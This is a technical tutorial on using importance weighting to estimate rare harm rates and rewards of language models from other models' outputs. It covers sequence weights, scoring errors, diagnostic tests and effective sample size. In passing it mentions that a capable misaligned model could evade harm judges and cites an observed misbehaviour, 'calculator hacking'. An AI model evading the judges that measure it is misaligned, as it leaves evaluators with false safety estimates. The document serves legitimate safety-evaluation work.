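# Diagnosing unreliable importance-weighted estimates in off-policy safety evaluation

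## What reweighting estimates and why it can fail

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision-making system would perform from data that a different system produced. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy in this sense because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and then draws one. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a new chatbot would behave and has responses from an older one. The evaluator can take a weighted average over the old responses. A response gets a large weight if the new model would produce it more often than the old one did, and a small weight if it would produce it less often. Statisticians call this importance weighting, or importance sampling.

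The target policy is the model under evaluation, together with its prompt and decoding settings (the temperature and other controls on how it picks words). The sampling policy is the model that produced the available responses. It may be an earlier deployment with logged outputs, or a model that the evaluator picks to generate responses, which statisticians call a proposal.

Evaluators usually want to estimate either the harm rate, which is the share of the target policy's responses that are harmful, or the mean reward, which is the average score, such as a user's rating, that its responses would earn. The harm rate is also an average, taken over labels that equal 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. A judge, either a person or another model, assigns these labels. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge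 model that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Reweighting can't correct wrong labels, and they warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could evade them.

### Why not simply run the target?

Labels can cost far more than text, so fresh sampling, which means running the target policy, labeling its outputs and taking the plain average, can be expensive even though the text is cheap to generate. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) consider a team that has human ratings of an older model's responses and wants the mean rating of a newer model, for which it has none. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran a benchmark on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A trusted label cost sixteen times as much as a cheap judge's score, even though the trusted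 label came from GPT-5 rather than a person.

Some outcomes, such as satisfaction ratings from real users, can be observed only in deployment. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) therefore compares alternative policies for a coaching assistant using logs of 23 sessions. Agents, which act through software tools, may cause harm during a trial run. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines the task as estimating a model's reward without running it in the real environment.

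Regenerating replies to old prompts only partly shows how a new model will behave in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a candidate model write the next reply and graded the result. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in production. But one misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns against a forecast of 1.7. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the regenerated setting and the real one. Regeneration also doesn't show how a user would react to the new reply.

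The remaining obstacle is that some harms are very rare. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, a harm needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Estimating the rate takes many more samples than observing the harm once. According to Owen's 2018 lecture *Monte Carlo*, estimating a probability ε to within about 10% takes roughly 100/ε plain samples, which is a million for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Safety-trained models do have harms in this range. Angell's group put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and its single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

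### The identity

Write p(y) for the probability that the target policy gives to a response y, q(y) for the probability under the sampling policy, and f(y) for the outcome, which is a harm label or a reward. Hold the prompt fixed. The target's average outcome μ is the sum, over all possible responses, of each outcome times the share of the time the target produces it. Now multiply and divide every term by q(y):

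$$\mu=\sum_y p(y)\,f(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(y)\,f(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The symbol E with a subscript q means the average over responses drawn from the sampling policy. The target's average is now an average over responses the evaluator already has, with each response multiplied by its importance weight, w(y). If the target gives some reply 2% of the time and the sampling policy gives it 10% of the time, that reply appears in the sample five times as often as it would under the target, so each copy counts for 0.2. When prompts vary but both models face the same mix of them, the prompt probabilities cancel and the weight keeps this form. Setting f(y) to 1 for every response shows that the expected weight is exactly 1.

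Dividing by q(y) is valid only where q(y) is above zero, so the estimate leaves out the harm from any response that the sampling policy can never produce. Language models seldom give a word a probability of exactly zero unless the decoding settings exclude it, so the condition is usually met. But a harmful response with a probability of one in a trillion also meets the condition, and in practice it will never be sampled.

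### Two estimates and ten responses

With n responses in hand, the evaluator replaces the expectation by a sample average. There are two standard ways to do it:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{unnormalised}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i f_i,\qquad\qquad \hat\mu_{\text{self-normalised}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Statisticians call the unnormalised estimate the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the version divided by the sum of the weights the Hájek estimator. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling and estimation equals the true value, but a single estimate can be far off, even above 100% for a harm rate. The Hájek estimate always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes in the sample. It usually has lower variance too, but it is biased, although *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) notes that this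 bias vanishes as the data grow.

The self-normalised estimate is often used with logged data. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, proposed it for learning from the logs of systems such as ad placement, which record feedback only for the actions the old policy took. It also works when an evaluator knows the probabilities only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels.

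For rare harms, the unnormalised estimate is preferable. If every response sampled from the proposal is harmful, the numerator and denominator of the self-normalised estimate are equal, so the estimate is 100% whatever the target's true rate. Even with the best possible proposal, Owen's bound implies that the self-normalised estimate has a relative error of at least about 2/√n for a rare event, or 20% with 100 samples. The unnormalised estimate has no such minimum. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, tested both estimates on Qwen 3 4B, using a copy of the model with its tendency to refuse removed as the proposal, and the self-normalised estimate did worse.

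Even when the arithmetic is correct, a weighted estimate of the new model's harm rate can depend almost entirely on one response. Suppose an evaluator has ten logged responses, nine with a weight of 0.2 and one with a weight of 8.2. The weights sum to 10, so dividing by their sum gives the same estimate as dividing by the number of responses. If the judge labels only the heavily weighted response harmful, the raw harm rate in the log is 10%, but the weighted rate is 8.2/10, or 82%. If the judge had labelled that response harmless too, the weighted rate would have been 0%. Each of the other nine labels can change the weighted rate by only two percentage points.

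### Weights for whole responses

A weight of 8.2 is mild by the standards of language models, because they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it. The weight of a whole response, the sequence weight, is therefore a product of token ratios:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}.$$

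An evaluator computes the importance weight by running the finished text through both models, summing each model's token log-probabilities, and exponentiating the difference between the two sums.

Small differences between the target's and the sampling policy's token probabilities compound over a response. If the target makes every token of a 300-token response 2% more likely than the sampling policy does, the sequence weight is 1.02 to the power 300, or about 380. If it makes every token 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.0023. Two target models whose token probabilities differ by only about 4% can therefore give weights that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, add that one badly mismatched token can have the same effect as many slightly mismatched ones.

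Most long responses from the sampling policy get weights below 1. Since the weights must average 1 in expectation, a few very large ones have to offset the rest, and a modest sample may contain none of them. Xiang and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data. Once the two distributions were far enough apart, nearly all the weights were close to zero and provided almost none of the correction they should have.

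### Logged outputs and chosen proposals

The same formula has two uses, which fail in different ways. In the first, the evaluator reuses logged outputs to judge a new policy. The sampling policy is already fixed, and nobody chose it with the new policy in mind. The evaluator often wants to estimate a mean reward, to which every kind of response contributes, so the log has to contain the full range of what the new model would typically write. A model with a new style, such as one that answers in half the length, may produce responses that the old model almost never wrote, and reweighting cannot add them to the log.

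In the second, the evaluator measures a rare harm by building a more harmful variant of the target. Angell and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards unsafe answers, and Yang and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters. Harmful responses are then common, but each has a weight far below 1 because the target is much less likely to write it than the variant is. The ideal proposal would write only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing μ, so real methods try to approximate it.

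Reweighting can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Angell's group estimated harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match their reference values. Those references are weak at that rarity, because each came from 10,000 plain samples, in which such a harm should appear about once. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harm. Yang's group used events with independently estimated reference probabilities. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, they needed only 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small early model, after training the proposal. The 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, which is far from precise but still useful when a probability can't be measured any other way.

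A chosen proposal fails when it rarely produces the kind of harm most common in the target. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. The target calls the user a numbskull once in a million responses and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the unsafe variant says "numbskull" all the time and almost never says "buffoon". The commenter was discussing the post's own extrapolation method, but reweighting has the same problem. A sample full of "numbskull" responses, all with similar tiny weights, gives an estimated insult rate near one in a million, which is eleven times too low. The estimate is still unbiased in the formal sense, because a very rare run would include a "buffoon" response with a huge weight, but nearly every actual run gives about the same low figure.

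### Three ways to fail

Reweighting can fail because the weights are wrong. The identity holds for the probabilities with which the two models actually produce text, and the probabilities an evaluator can obtain may differ from those. Landesberg and Narayan included a clone of the logging model in their benchmark, for which every weight should have been 1. The weights they computed were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 26% of the nominal size.

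As in the ten-response example, a single observation can dominate the estimate even when the weights are correct. Owen's lecture estimates the probability that a ten-step software project takes more than 70 days. With his first choice of sampling distribution, one observation out of 10,000 received about 43% of the total weight. By the usual measure, effective sample size, the 10,000 draws were equivalent to about five.

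The third failure comes from outputs that were never sampled. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied rare inputs, not rare outputs, and found that for the rarest targets importance sampling often drew no triggering case and returned an estimate of zero. An estimate of zero at least looks suspicious, whereas the numbskull figure does not. Yang and colleagues caution that the observed weights provide no guarantee about paths to the event that were never sampled.

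If the heavy response is removed from the ten, the remaining nine are all harmless and each has a weight of 0.2. The weights are then perfectly even, and the self-normalised estimate is 0%. The only sign of the missing response is that the weights average 0.2 when they should average 1. With a harm as rare as the buffoon, even that sign is too small to notice, because leaving the harm out lowers the expected average weight by only 0.00001.

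## Checking the likelihoods and the average weight

Effective sample size and Pareto k-hat, the usual diagnostics for importance weights, measure how uneven the weights are, but they don't measure whether the weights are correct. A scoring bug that gave every response a weight of 1 would produce a perfect effective sample size, however much the two models differed. So an evaluator has to check the probabilities used to compute the weights before looking at how uneven the weights are.

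### Scoring a stored response

To find the probability of a stored response, the evaluator feeds the prompt and response into the model and records the probability of each response token given the text before it. This is called teacher forcing because the model always continues from the stored text rather than from tokens it generated itself. A model generates one token at a time, but it can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out.

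The evaluator needs software that returns these probabilities. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can return log-probabilities for the tokens of a prompt, according to its *v1 guide*, so an evaluator can include the stored response in the prompt. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models. Among companies that host open-weight models, they found that only Fireworks AI supported it reliably. Even so, they lost 39 of their 5,000 prompts, 11 because the logging model's scores failed their checks and 28 because the target models' scores were missing.

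### How the scores go wrong

A tokeniser can often split the same text in more than one way. Suppose the sampling policy wrote "unsafe" as "un" followed by "safe", and the log kept only the text. The tokeniser may later turn the word into a single token, which has a different probability. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend passing on the token IDs themselves. That works only if both models use the same tokeniser. Otherwise, the weight depends on the probability of the text, summed over every way of splitting it, and scoring one standard split only approximates this sum. The evaluator should also score the token that ends the response, since two models may differ mainly in when they stop.

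A chat model receives a conversation inside a template, which adds markers for the speakers and sometimes a default system prompt. Changing the template can shift the probability of every token in the response. Landesberg and Narayan therefore require the scoring service to return a fingerprint of the exact template and tokeniser, and they reject model names that can later point to a new version. They also send the same request several times and require the scores to agree to within 0.0000001. Finally, they check that the log-probability of the prompt plus the log-probability of the response given the prompt equals the log-probability of the two together.

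Decoding settings change the probabilities too. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 96% and 4%. An evaluator who ignores the temperature overstates the probability of the rarer token by a factor of 2.4.

This mistake is easy to make because vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies the temperature or any penalties. Correcting these values requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, since the rescaling depends on every token's probability. Landesberg and Narayan sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and treated their scores as the exact sampling probabilities, which is right only if the scoring service also applied that temperature.

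### Outputs that top-p and top-k remove

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the rest. If the sampling policy used either method, reweighting its samples cannot account for the responses that the method excluded.

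Rare harms are especially easy to miss this way. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a refusal 98% of the time, almost always starting with the same word, and otherwise starts with "Sure". If the logged responses were sampled with top-p at 0.95, the refusal's first word exceeds that threshold by itself, so "Sure" is never sampled. Even a million logged responses would then contain no examples of what follows "Sure", although a target policy that samples without top-p would still comply 2% of the time. Using top-p only for the target policy is less harmful, because some logged responses get a weight of zero but the log still covers everything the target can write.

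*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) gives the exact ratio when the target and the sampling policy are the same model, except that the sampling policy cuts off some tokens. For every token that survives, the ratio equals the share of probability that the cut kept. If the cut removes 1% of the probability at each of 400 steps, every response in the log has a correct weight of 0.99 to the power 400, or about 0.018. The sampling policy could have written only that same share, about 1.8%, of the target's 400-token responses.

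This does not show up at all in the raw log-probabilities. As Wang and colleagues note, vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from before the cut. These give a ratio of 1 at every token, so every weight is 1, and so is the average weight.

The simplest remedy is to sample without a cut. *Stale but Stable* (2026) did this in its training experiments by setting top-p to 1 and turning top-k off. Another is to apply the sampling policy's cut to the target as well, but the estimate then describes the target with that cut, which may not be the system users will use.

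### Engines that disagree on identical weights

Developers often use one program to generate text and another to train the model or score its outputs. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that two such programs, vLLM and the training library FSDP, can give significantly different token probabilities for the same model. Computers round at each step of a calculation, and the programs order those steps differently and may use different precision. The probabilities may differ between generating and scoring even within one program. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, one participant suspected that processing a text token by token gave slightly different results from processing it in one pass.

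The differences look negligible for a single token, but they add up. Suppose each token's log-ratio has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about 5% of the ratio. The variances add over a response of 400 tokens:

$$\operatorname{sd}(\log w)=\sqrt{400\times 0.05^2}=1.$$

An error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the sequence weight by 2.7, and for about one response in twenty the weight is off by more than a factor of 7. At 1,600 tokens the standard deviation is 2.

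An error of 0.05 is realistic. *Stale but Stable* reports a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two distributions) of around 0.001 between its trainer and its sampler. Normally distributed log-ratios with a standard deviation of 0.05 give a similar KL divergence, about 0.00125 per token. In practice the errors are less evenly spread than in this example. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a few tokens on which the engines disagree sharply and the ratio becomes very large.

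Errors in the same direction are worse because they grow in proportion to length rather than to its square root. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical limits for a response's average token ratio, and a training system discards responses outside that range. Even a ratio of 1.001 at every token gives a weight of 1.49 after 400 tokens.

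Higher precision can remove much of the problem. *Sampler Replay* (2026) found that when the model's final layer used 32-bit numbers, the ratio between trainer and sampler was nearly always 1. Li and colleagues list other fixes, including low-level routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the machine is handling at once. Training systems also correct their updates for the mismatch, but an evaluator first needs to know how large the mismatch is.

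### The identity test

The identity test measures the scoring error directly, by treating the sampling policy as if it were the target.

1. Take a few hundred responses from the sampling policy, with the token numbers and the log-probabilities recorded when it wrote them. If the log has no such record, generate new responses and record them.
2. Score these responses with the same model, prompt, template and decoding settings, using the software that will score the target.
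3. Subtract the recorded log-probability of each response from its new score, and exponentiate. Every weight should be 1.

The two sets of numbers must come from separate calculations. Dividing a recorded probability by itself gives 1 even if the record is wrong, and scoring the responses twice with the same software tests only whether the software is deterministic.

When the weights aren't 1, the token ratios usually reveal the cause. Large errors from the first token onwards suggest a different template or system prompt. If every ratio is a little below 1, the recorded probabilities probably include a top-p or top-k cut that the new scores leave out. A wrong temperature pushes the ratios for likely and unlikely tokens in opposite directions, while rounding errors scatter around 1. The standard deviation of the log sequence weights shows how much the errors matter. At 0.1, a typical weight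 is off by about 10%, which is tolerable for most purposes. At 1, the weights are mostly noise for any target close to the sampling policy. Landesberg and Narayan's clone policy, whose weights should all have been 1, failed this way.

Li and colleagues use the same comparison to separate scoring error from real change. Write A for the engine that generated the responses and B for the engine that scores them. Each token's log-ratio splits exactly into two parts:

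$$\log\frac{p_B}{q_A}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_B}{q_B}}_{\text{between the models}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{q_B}{q_A}}_{\text{between the engines}}.$$

The identity test measures how much of the difference in likelihoods comes from the engines. If that part is as large as the part that comes from the models, the weights are a poor measure of how the target differs from the sampling policy.

The test can't detect a mistake that both sets of numbers share. For example, if the recorded log-probabilities and the new scores both leave out the temperature, every weight is still 1. One way to find such a mistake is to sample the first token of a reply several thousand times and compare each token's frequency with its recorded probability.

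### The average-weight test

The expected weight is 1 whenever the probabilities are correct and the sampling policy can produce everything the target policy can. The average-weight test compares the sample's average weight with 1.

1. Compute the unnormalised weights of all the responses, before any truncation or rescaling.
2. Calculate their average and its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of responses. If there are several responses per prompt, average within each prompt first and use the number of prompts.
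3. Look for an explanation if the average is more than about two standard errors from 1.

With 2,500 responses and weights with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average weight is 0.04, so an average of 0.85 instead of the expected 1 would be a clear failure.

The log must also be a fair sample of the sampling policy's responses. Li and colleagues warn that filtering responses by their reward, or delaying long ones, makes the sample depend on the outcome. An evaluator who knows how the filtering worked can correct for it in the test. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, proposed the test for an advertising log that kept every clicked ad but only a tenth of the others. They counted each remaining unclicked ad ten times. A safety log that keeps all flagged conversations and a sample of the rest needs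 the same kind of correction.

This test can catch the shared temperature mistake. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the sampling policy gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the target gives them 80% and 20%. Both models run at 0.7, but the evaluator uses the probabilities from temperature 1. The average token ratio is then 0.935, and over 20 such tokens the average weight falls to 0.26.

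But the test can miss errors that the identity test finds. If two engines disagree, each still defines a proper probability distribution, so the expected weight stays at 1 even when individual weights are badly off. The test does detect random errors in the reported scores that are unrelated to which tokens the model drew. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the log of the sequence weight, they raise the average of weights that should all be 1 to about 1.65.

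Self-normalising makes the test useless, because dividing the weights by their average forces the new average to be 1. Landesberg and Narayan's logging format stores self-normalised weights, so anyone using it would have to recompute the raw weights from the log-probabilities to run the test. Self-normalising does no harm if every weight is wrong by the same factor. But if the sampling policy can produce only half of the target policy's output, the raw weights average 0.5, and the self-normalised estimate presents the harm rate for that half as the rate for all of the output.

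Correct weights can also have a low average. Suppose the target policy differs from the sampling policy enough that the token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 400 tokens, the log of the weight has a standard deviation of 4. If it is normally distributed, its mean must be −8 for the expected weight to be 1, so a typical weight is about 0.0003. Half of the expected total comes from the roughly one response in 32,000 whose weight is above about 3,000. A sample of 1,000 responses will probably contain none of these and have an average far below 1.

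Lefortier and colleagues saw this in the advertising log, which came from a system that recorded its probabilities and gave every possible banner some chance of appearing. Their target policy picked products uniformly at random. The average weight was 0.982 for banners with one product but 0.373 (99% confidence interval ±0.115) for banners with five. The interval fell well short of 1 because its width came from the same sample, which lacked the largest weights. The self-normalised estimate was misleading, putting the click rate of random five-product banners at 157 per 10,000, against 126 for the policy that produced the log.

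A small gap between the average weight and 1 can also be misleading. When the target policy followed the logging policy 31 times out of 32 and picked at random otherwise, the average weight for five-product banners was 0.980, with an interval of plus or minus 0.004. The average was as many standard errors from 1 as before, because mixing in the logging policy had shrunk the gap and the interval by the same factor.

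Zenati, Bietti and colleagues object in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) that the average weight comes with no precise rule for rejecting an estimate, and they use effective sample size instead. The standard error provides a rule when the weights are moderate, but the five-product banners show how it fails when they are not. A failed test is still worth investigating. If the identity test has passed, a larger sample can help distinguish the remaining causes. As the sample grows, the average tends to rise, often in jumps, if the original sample was missing large weights, and it settles below 1 if the sampling policy can't produce some of the target policy's outputs.

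The average-weight test doesn't suit a proposal built to find a rare harm. The ideal proposal would fail it because its weights average to the harm rate instead of 1. Real proposals also produce too few of the harmless responses that make up most of the target's output. The evaluator can still run the identity test on the proposal's own outputs.

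## Computing and reading the effective sample size

Correct weights can still be so uneven that a few responses decide the estimate. Evaluators usually measure this with the effective sample size (ESS), a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, whose 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* is the standard reference:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Pollsters often oversample some groups, then weight the answers to compensate, which makes the average noisier. If the weights are fixed and the answers are independent with the same variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. A plain average of m answers has a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is the ESS given by Kish's formula, so a poll of 1,000 people with an ESS of 600 is about as precise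 as an unweighted poll of 600.

In the ten-response example, nine weights are 0.2 and one is 8.2. They sum to 10 and their squares sum to 67.6, so the ESS is 100/67.6, or about 1.5, which means the ten labelled responses give roughly as precise an estimate as 1.5 equally weighted ones would.

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ESS unchanged, so an evaluator can compute it from self-normalised weights. For the same reason, if long responses have weights that may be too small for a computer to store, the evaluator can subtract the largest log-weight from every log-weight before exponentiating. If the estimate self-normalises within each prompt, the evaluator also needs to compute the ESS within each prompt, because the overall ESS can be high even when a single response has all the weight for some prompts.

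The formula can also be written in terms of the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{1}{1+\text{CV}^2}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)},\qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]-1.$$

The equality holds for any sample. The ten weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5.76, so it gives 1/(1 + 5.76), or 14.8%, which is again about 1.5 out of 10. The approximation holds in large samples. Correct weights have an expected value of 1, so their squared CV estimates their variance under the sampling policy, which is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the sampling policy. The observed ESS therefore estimates how far apart the two models are.

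### How the outcome drops out

Kish's derivation doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the importance weight and the harm label both depend on the response, whereas a pollster can set the weights before hearing the answers. Augustine Kong gave a separate derivation for importance sampling in a 1992 technical report, and Kong, Jun Liu and Wing Hung Wong used the result in a 1994 paper on missing data. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reconstructed the full derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, because Kong's report had left out the last steps.

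The argument starts from a definition that does involve the outcome. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) describes it as the number of independent draws from the target that would give the same variance as the weighted estimate:

$$\text{ESS}_{\text{true}}=n\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{plain average of } n \text{ target draws})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{self-normalised estimate})}.$$

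Nobody can compute this without knowing the answer already, so Kong approximated it. In the notation used here, the steps are as follows.

1. Ignore the bias of the self-normalised estimate and count only its variance. In small samples this makes the estimate look better than it is.
2. Replace the ratio of two sums by a linear approximation, which statisticians call the delta method. The variance becomes the average of w(f − μ)² over the target's responses, divided by n.
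3. Split that average into two parts:
$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,(f-\mu)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_p[w]\,\operatorname{Var}_p(f)+\operatorname{Cov}_p\big(w,\,(f-\mu)^2\big).$$
Then drop the covariance.
4. The outcome's variance now appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the definition and cancels. The average weight over the target's responses equals 1 plus the variance of the weights under the sampling policy, so the ESS is n/(1 + Var(w)).
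5. Put sample averages in place of the true ones, and allow weights known only up to a constant, although step 4 assumed an expected weight of exactly 1.

Step 3 removes the outcome from the formula. Kong, Liu and Wong admitted they could not guarantee that the dropped term was small, but they liked that the formula didn't involve the outcome.

For harm rates, the dropped term can be nearly all of the variance. Suppose the target is harmful in 1% of its responses and the logged model was harmful in 0.05%, with no other difference between them. Harmful responses then have a weight of 20, and the rest have weights of about 0.99. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 85% of the logged responses, while keeping the covariance gives 5%. The 5% figure is right, because 10,000 logged responses contain about five harmful ones, as many as an evaluator would expect in 500 fresh responses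 from the target.

The ESS can also understate the precision of an estimate. Suppose the target produces a harmful response once in 10,000 and the proposal does so half the time, but the relative probabilities within the harmful responses, and within the harmless ones, are the same for both. The ESS is then 50% of n. Yet even the self-normalised estimate of the harm rate is about as precise as one from 2,500 times as many responses sampled directly from the target. Elvira and colleagues regard the upper limit of n as a serious defect, because a good proposal can beat plain sampling and an ESS capped at n can't reflect that.

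Elvira and colleagues found errors in both directions in simulations with normal distributions, where they could calculate the true ESS. When the sampling distribution had the wrong mean, the formula always overstated the true ESS, and the gap widened as the means moved apart. When it had the right mean but too wide a spread, the formula often understated the true ESS, which was above n for moderate spreads. This contradicts a common belief that a high ESS proves little but a low one always means failure. The formula also can't fall below 1, even if the estimate has infinite variance and its true ESS is zero, a problem that Pareto k-hat addresses more directly. To account for the outcome, they suggest replacing w with w|f|, which for a harm rate means computing the ESS from the harmful responses alone.

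In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), Dutta, Liu and Tang object that evaluators treat the ESS as a measure of error, although the same normalised weights can produce estimates with very different errors. An ESS of 100 implies a standard error of about 0.02 points if user ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but about 0.15 if the standard deviation is 1.5. Strictly, their objection is to how people read the ESS, which was only ever a comparison with plain sampling. Even with perfect weights, a sample can miss a rare harm. If the target and sampling policies are identical, 1,000 responses have an ESS of 1,000, but about 90% of such samples will contain no example of a harm with a rate of one in 10,000.

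Their second objection is that an evaluator can't use the ESS to choose among estimators that don't rely on weights alone. The direct method trains a model to predict the reward of a response, then averages its predictions over the responses the target would write. Fitted Q-evaluation does something similar for tasks with several steps. These estimates are wrong when the predictor is wrong, and the ESS doesn't measure that error. Hybrid methods use weights to correct the predictor, so their precision depends on both. Dutta and colleagues would rather report the width of a confidence interval, and test by simulation how often such intervals contain the true value. Evaluators can then compare different estimators on the same scale, though an interval computed from a sample with no harmful responses can have zero width.

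### The effect of length

Chi-squared divergence grows very quickly with the length of a response. Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, which makes a typical token about 10% more or less likely under the target. Over T tokens the log of the sequence weight has a variance s² of 0.01T and is roughly normal. A weight with a normal logarithm and an expected value of 1 has an expected square of exp(s²), so

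$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-s^2}.$$

At 100 tokens, s² is 1 and the ESS is 37% of n. At 500 tokens, s² is 5 and the ESS is 0.67% of n, so 1,000 responses are equivalent to about seven. Doubling the length squares the fraction. Reweighting between two models may therefore work well on one-paragraph answers but fail on full-page ones, even though the models differ by the same amount at every token.

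An ESS computed over the whole log can hide a low ESS among the long responses. The evaluator should compute it separately for short and long responses, particularly if the harmful responses tend to be long, as detailed instructions usually are.

At 1,000 tokens, the true ESS is 0.0045% of the sample size, which is less than 0.05 for a sample of 1,000 responses. The sample ESS is never below 1, so for 1,000 responses it is always at least 0.1%, more than 20 times too high.

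### A perfect score from a bad sample

A worse error occurs when the large weights are missing from the sample. Suppose a new model opens 30% of its replies with a numbered plan, and the logged model did so once in 10,000 replies. A logged reply that opens with a plan has a weight of 0.3/0.0001, or 3,000. If the models otherwise agree, every other reply has a weight of about 0.70.

About 90% of samples of 1,000 logged replies contain no plan. Every weight in these samples is 0.70, so the computed ESS is 1,000 out of 1,000. The true ESS is about 0.1% of the sample size, which makes the sample worth roughly one fresh reply. If the harm is in the plans, the estimated harm rate is zero, with no apparent uncertainty, while the true rate is up to 30%. The only sign of the problem is the average weight, which is 0.70 when it should be 1.

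If the log happens to include one reply with a plan, that reply takes 81% of the total weight, and the ESS drops from 1,000 to 1.5. Yet this log is more informative than the one without a plan, because it contains evidence that plans exist and matter. Someone who compared several logs and kept the one with the highest ESS would be choosing samples that missed the plans.

The general reason, which Martino and Elvira (2026) give in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, is that equal weights occur when the responses come from the target itself, but can also occur when every response comes from a flat stretch in the target's tail. The formula depends only on the weights, not on which responses have them, so a thousand copies of one response would also get the maximum effective sample size.

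### How many responses are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked how large a sample has to be before the estimate is likely to be close to the truth. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the sampling policy, which is the average log-weight over responses that the target would write:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_p[\log w],\qquad n\approx e^{L}.$$

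A typical response from the target has a log-weight near L, so the sampling policy produces it about exp(L) times less often than the target does. With far fewer than exp(L) draws, the sample probably lacks the kind of response that makes up most of the target's output. The exact theorem accounts for spread in the log-weights. If the log-weights of the target's responses typically vary by s around L, a sample somewhat above exp(L + s) is enough, and one well below exp(L − s) fails for at least some outcomes. The proof of failure uses the constant 1 as the outcome, so a sample that is too small has an average weight well below 1. A similar result holds for the self-normalised estimate.

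If the log-weights are normal, L is s²/2, and the sample size given by the KL divergence is the square root of the one given by the variance of the weights.

| Tokens | ESS/n | Responses per effective response | exp(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.67% | 150 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 490 million | 22,000 |

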